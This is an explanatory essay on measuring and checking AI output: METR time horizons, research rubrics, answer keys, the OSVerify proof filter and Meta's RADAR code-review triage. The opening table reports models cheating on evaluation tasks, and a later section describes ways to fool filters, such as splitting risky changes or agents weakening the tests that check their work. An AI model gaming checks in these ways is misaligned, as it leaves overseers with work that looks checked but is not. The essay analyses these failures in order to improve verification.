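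| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of these tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

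METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but it relied on benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review dealt with confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's next major update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite contains much longer tasks, and the times people would need for them are estimates (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains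 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The longest time horizons therefore depend more on judgements about how long people would take, and less on measurement.

### Rubrics for open-ended research

Evaluators usually can't write tests for a piece of research, because many different results could be good. They write a rubric instead.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, gives an agent one of 20 machine-learning papers and requires it to reproduce the main results with code written from scratch. OpenAI wrote each rubric with the paper's authors, dividing the work into smaller and smaller parts until a grader could mark each one as pass or fail. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these parts, or about 416 per paper, and the score is a weighted average of the marks.

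A partial score can be misleading. Suppose a rubric gives half the weight to the code, a quarter to running the experiments and a quarter to matching the paper's results. An agent that passes 60% of the code items, runs every experiment and matches none of the results scores 55% (30 + 25 + 0), though most scientists would call its work a failed replication.

Writing one rubric took an expert several full days, and marking one attempt by hand takes tens of hours. OpenAI therefore used a model as the grader and compared its marks with those of human experts. o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 at a cost of about $66 per paper. Marks that are too generous and marks that are too harsh partly cancel out in the total over 416 items, unless the grader consistently favours polished code that doesn't work.

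The best agent scored 21% in the original test. On three of the papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% after 48 hours, while the best model scored 27%. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, uses shorter research problems, each with a ten-point rubric written by scientists. A model grades each answer, and seven points or more counts as correct. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 25%. A passing answer can still contain a three-point mistake, which might invalidate its conclusion.

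A rubric works only if its authors know beforehand what a good answer contains. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's own researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on the opinions of a few judges, but they fit the pattern in Kosmos's reports, where data analyses were much more reliable than interpretations.

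### Answer keys and open problems

A mathematics benchmark can avoid tests and rubrics by requiring a single final answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for it, and a program compares a model's answer with a key. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

When the answer key for a problem is wrong, a correct answer fails and only an answer with the same mistake passes. If five of a benchmark's 50 keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%. Wrong keys are easy to overlook while models fail almost every problem, because each one looks like another model failure. Once models are strong, evaluators can look for problems where several good models give the same answer and it differs from the key. They still have to check whether the key is wrong, since models often share mistakes.

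On the hardest tier of the corrected version, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Little room remains to measure any improvement beyond that.

Benchmarks of open problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, have no answer key. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found, and solving one of the problems would be a contribution to mathematics. But marking takes far more work, because somebody has to check a complete proof, either with a proof assistant or by reading it. A failure is also less informative than usual, since the problem may be too hard for anyone to solve.

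Even a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found solutions in published papers. Finding them was useful, but counting them as new proofs in a benchmark would have been wrong.

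### Using a score to judge one output

A benchmark score is an average, and a model's success rate usually varies from task to task. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming that the model succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a first attempt at a new task of this length has about a 50% chance of success. If it fails, a second attempt has only about a 17% chance, because most failures come from tasks that the model always fails.

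The user also needs to know whether the benchmark tested for what they need. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks, but maintainers would merge only half of the passing patches, so only 40% of its patches are good. The user's own check never rejects a good patch and misses one bad patch in five. If 80% of the model's patches were good, about 5% of the patches that pass this check would be bad. Because only 40% are good, about 23% of those that pass are bad.

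Real tasks differ from benchmark tasks as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at Google and OpenAI use models. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that the benchmark horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

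Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because a company's own staff may do a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders whose times are used in benchmarks. Adjusting for this would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam also estimated the benchmark horizons from another index of ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The direction of the gap is plausible, because evaluators remove vague and impossible tasks from benchmarks, while staff still give such tasks to agents.

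Scores are useful for choosing between models and following progress, but a user's own records are usually better for estimating p on a particular kind of work. If a team has carefully checked 50 of an agent's changes to its own code and found 40 of them right, the agent's success rate on that work is probably between 67% and 89%. The team can then estimate how many of the next 50 changes will be wrong, but it still has to check them to find out which ones.

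## Making output cheaper to check and choosing what to check

A team can spend less time checking an agent's changes by making each check quicker or by checking fewer changes, and scientists can do the same with papers.

### What a checker spends time on

Ma attributes much of the effort of checking a paper to its form. An author writes with something like a graph in mind, made up of claims, the evidence for each, and the assumptions that connect them. Turning the graph into paragraphs drops many of these connections, and a checker has to rebuild them before judging the argument. For example, a paper might conclude that a new battery suits electric cars in cold countries, based on a test the researchers ran at 20°C. The checker has to find the test and notice the temperature.

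Every careful reader repeats this work. Suppose rebuilding the argument takes each reader three hours, and the author could have written it out explicitly in ten. With two readers, writing it out takes more time than it saves, but with 40 it saves 110 hours overall. The author does all the extra work while the readers save the time, which is roughly why Ma thinks earlier attempts at structured publishing stalled. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the structuring now.

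A producer can take over some of the checker's other tasks too:

| What the checker has to do | What the producer can supply | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the argument | Explicit claims, assumptions and dependencies | Prototypes only |
| Trace sources | A link from each claim to the data, code or passage behind it | AI agents answer questions about the work better |
| Rerun the analysis | Runnable code, data and exact settings | AI agents reproduce somewhat more results |
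| Find out what else the author tried | A record of failed attempts | Mixed results with AI agents |
| Judge significance | Very little | None |

Significance depends on what a field already knows and cares about, so better documentation hardly helps with it.

### Moving work to the producer

The simplest step is to submit smaller pieces. If checking time grows with length to the power 1.5, as *NOVA* assumes, splitting a change into four equal parts halves the total checking time. This works only if a reviewer can judge each part alone, since four changes to a payment system can each look harmless but together charge a customer twice.

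Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions with arrows showing which supports or contradicts which. A reviewer can attach an objection to one claim, and a program flags structural faults, such as a claim marked as supported when nothing in the graph supports it. The blueprint is modeled on a tool that Lean users use to divide a long proof into small statements. Lean can confirm each of those statements, but no program can confirm that an experiment supports a claim. Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves checkers time.

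Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose replacing the paper with a package of files containing the claims and reasoning, the code with its settings, the raw results, and a record of what the researchers tried. They found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 details that experts considered necessary for reproducing them.

They then compared AI agents given the packages with agents given the paper and, for 15 of the 23 papers, its code. The packages raised the share of questions about the research that agents answered correctly from 72.4% to 93.7%, and the rate of successful reproduction from 57.4% to 64.4%. Human readers might benefit less. The packages also drew on the experts' lists, which contain details the papers omit, so the experiment shows that supplying missing details helps, but not how much the new format adds.

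Runnable checks could save more time than links. Each claim in this format already states its conditions and what would disprove it, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence meets that standard. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a tool that adds a runnable check and keeps the original claim beside it, so that a reviewer can compare the two. As with a Lean statement, a check that tests something slightly different from the claim could pass while providing little evidence for the claim itself.

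A record of failed attempts lets a checker see how hard the author had to search for a result. *XScientist* (2026), a system for long-running AI research, keeps its bugs and abandoned branches for this reason. The final successful experiment alone doesn't show whether the system changed its measure of success halfway or dropped a comparison that went badly. If an agent records every analysis, a checker can also see how many it ran before finding a significant result.

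Such records can also help the next researcher. Liu and colleagues calculate that 90.2% of the money spent on 24,008 attempts by agents at research-engineering tasks went to failed runs. On five open-ended tasks, notes on earlier failures sped agents up but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying new approaches.

### The price of a checkable answer

A producer can also supply a program that generates the answer and that anyone can test. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured the cost of doing this on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "colour every yellow plus sign light blue", and apply it to a new grid.

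Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93 puzzles when it only had to give the final grid. When it had to write a program that produced the grid, using a small purpose-built vocabulary, the best set-up solved 68. Programs also took more computing. With one attempt per new grid, answers without programs scored 63.8 under the benchmark's usual scoring and used 1.39 model calls per puzzle. Matching that score took 5.16 calls per puzzle with programs improved by an automatic search and 9.9 with programs straight from the model.

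The researchers got some of this back, because a computer can run a program on the example pairs without calling the model again:

- Starting from two programs per puzzle, a search that altered and recombined them solved about nine more puzzles than the two programs alone, with no further model calls.
- The system could stop once it had two programs that reproduced every example and gave different answers to the new grid. This saved up to 38% of the permitted calls when it only sampled programs, and up to 49% with the search.

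Nobody can test a bare answer this way, so that version has no comparable signal to stop.

Passing the examples was poor evidence that a program was right. The researchers found a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but for at least 38 of those (36%) the submitted programs failed on the new grid. The model's bare answers were more reliable than the passing programs, with 77% right across all the puzzles. The test did reject very few correct programs, since almost no program that failed an example solved the new grid.

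A person can read a program and see that its rule is odd, but can't do this with a bare grid. In a second experiment, on correcting errors in quantum computers, rewriting a standard method in a small vocabulary exposed a setting that the usual software does not let users change. Adjusting it cut the error rate from 47.66% to 5.15%. Whether programs are worth using when they solve fewer puzzles than bare answers therefore depends on whether anyone will read them. The gap may not shrink as models improve, since with a newer model it grew to more than 30 puzzles.

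### A filter that protects rare valid results

Even well-documented results can arrive faster than experts can read them, so someone has to triage them, deciding which get expert attention, in what order and how much. If a filter in a search for new proofs discards a valid proof, the discovery may be lost for good, whereas if it passes an invalid one, an expert wastes some time.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix a limit on the share of valid solutions a filter may reject, such as 5%, and reject as many invalid ones as possible within it. Their system, OSVerify, works as follows:

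1. A model splits the solution in two and splits each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole.
2. For each piece, the model sees the problem and the full solution and lists possible errors.
3. A second call takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system repeats this 16 times per error.
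4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error received. If the score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the solution. Otherwise an expert reads it.

The idea is that judging a specific accusation is easier than finding a fault somewhere in a long argument. The main comparison was with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The researchers chose a relatively weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a checker's own ability.

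| Source of the solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard competition problems | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Research problems | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

More votes did not close the gap. Raising them from 16 to 64 left voting about where it was.

If one research proof in a hundred is valid, then without a filter an expert has to read 100 proofs for each valid one. At the rates in the table's last row, that falls to about 68 with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained version, 39 of which are still wrong.

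Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds behind the table by looking at the test solutions, so the 5% limit is not guaranteed to hold for new ones. A smaller experiment came closer to such a guarantee. They set the threshold so that the filter would reject at most one of 100 other valid competition solutions. A filter that really rejects 5% of valid solutions would reject one or none of the 100 only about 4% of the time. On the test set, OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Voting, with its threshold set by the same rule, rejected no solutions, valid or invalid.

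The guarantee holds only if new valid solutions resemble the 100 used to set the threshold. A proof of an open problem may depend on an unfamiliar idea, and model judges tend to mark down answers from stronger models. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the valid solutions that are most important to keep.

The researchers also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after correction. This makes it useful for finding mistakes. If it were used to filter out bad papers, it would have to class all those mistakes as minor to avoid discarding 11 results that were essentially right.

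### Letting low-risk code through

Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses triage for the opposite purpose. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that picks out code changes that can go ahead without a human reviewer. An AI-written change has to pass several stages:

1. Rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and anything that needs special approval.
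2. A model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Most AI-written changes must be among the safest 20%, though kinds of automated work with a good record need only be among the safest 50%.
3. A language model reads the change. It must class every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then goes into the shared code.

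The limit is stricter for changes written by people, with only the safest 5% passing by default. Authors can merge these immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards, and the safest of them need no review.

RADAR's mistakes have different consequences from OSVerify's. If RADAR is too cautious, a change goes to a human reviewer, as it would have without RADAR, so Meta can use strict rules. If it is too lenient, faulty code reaches users.

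RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Engineers reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of that difference could come from selection, since RADAR picks changes that look safe. A fairer test would send a random half of the approved changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups. The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by over 330%, which is impossible because a reduction can't exceed 100%. The figure probably means that other changes took several times as long.

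For scientific claims there is only a proposal, in the ICLR workshop paper *Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science*, to rank them using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a claim is later confirmed, so the price gives a rough probability of confirmation. Claims would gain status as they passed deeper checks. The paper reports no results, and the market could not work alone because someone has to test some of the claims before the contracts can pay out.

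### When checking less is reasonable

By the expected-cost formula, a check is worth less when mistakes do less harm, so one alternative to checking is to limit the harm.

Companies often release a change to a small share of users, watch for trouble, and undo it if necessary. In the earlier four-hour example, accepting outputs unchecked was best when a mistake wasted less than about 8 hours. Suppose a mistake wastes 40 hours if nobody notices it early and 2 hours if monitoring catches it during a limited release. If monitoring catches nine in ten mistakes, the average mistake wastes 5.8 hours, and skipping the check becomes the better choice. This works only if the harm shows up quickly in something people measure and they can really undo the change. They can't undo a leak of customers' data, or a false scientific claim, since withdrawing the paper doesn't undo the work that others have based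 on it.

Spot checks suit large numbers of similar outputs. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a week and a person reads 50 at random, a fault that affects one change in ten will appear in about five of those 50. But a single disastrous change has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. Spot checks therefore measure quality and reveal common faults, but they are reasonable only where no single mistake can do great damage.

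Random checks can also deter carelessness. If a contributor saves an hour by submitting unread work and loses the equivalent of 30 hours when caught, checking more than one submission in 30 makes the shortcut lose more time on average than it saves. An agent has nothing comparable to lose. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that peer review assumed contributors whom others could question and sanction. The penalty therefore has to fall on the person or company that submits the agent's work.

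Liability applies the same idea to harm after release. Catalini and colleagues expect it to make companies willing to pay more for checks, and an insurer could offer lower premiums to companies that check well. Liability makes sense when someone can trace the harm to its source, put a price on it and collect the money, as with billing errors. It works badly for research, where a wrong result may waste a week of work for each of hundreds of readers, none of whom loses enough to make a claim. Insurers also need a history of losses to set premiums, and there is no such history for a new kind of agent.

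### How these remedies fail

Good documentation can make a weak claim more convincing. Kosmos's claim about the protein ATF3, for example, linked to one result just under the significance threshold. A busy reader may be reassured merely by seeing the link. The ARC programs that passed every example but used the wrong rule were misleading in a similar way.

People and models also learn what a filter looks for. Ma accepts that someone could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose, or hide the hard part of an argument inside one large node. A developer in a hurry could get a risky change past RADAR by splitting it into pieces that each look safe. Training a model on a filter's verdicts would teach it the same tricks, as training on any fixed reward would. RADAR requires human review for automated tasks with "test" in their names, which makes it harder for an agent to weaken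 the tests that check its work.

Experts can check a random sample of what a filter accepts to see whether producers have learned to fool it. False rejects are much harder to measure this way. If one proof in a hundred is valid and OSVerify performs as it did on research problems, an expert would have to read about 1,150 rejected proofs to expect to find a valid one. Adding proofs already known to be valid to the stream and counting how many the filter rejects takes much less expert time, though these proofs may be more conventional than the discoveries the filter is meant to let through.

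Filters also depend on the skill of the reviewers whose work they reduce. When Nie and colleagues re-examined one of their test sets, they found serious errors in five solutions labeled valid, and an expert confirmed each correction. If a filter handles all the easy cases, junior reviewers may never learn to do this kind of checking, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. A team can prevent that by having junior reviewers check some changes the filter would have passed. These reviews use time the filter was supposed to save, but they can also serve as the random sample.
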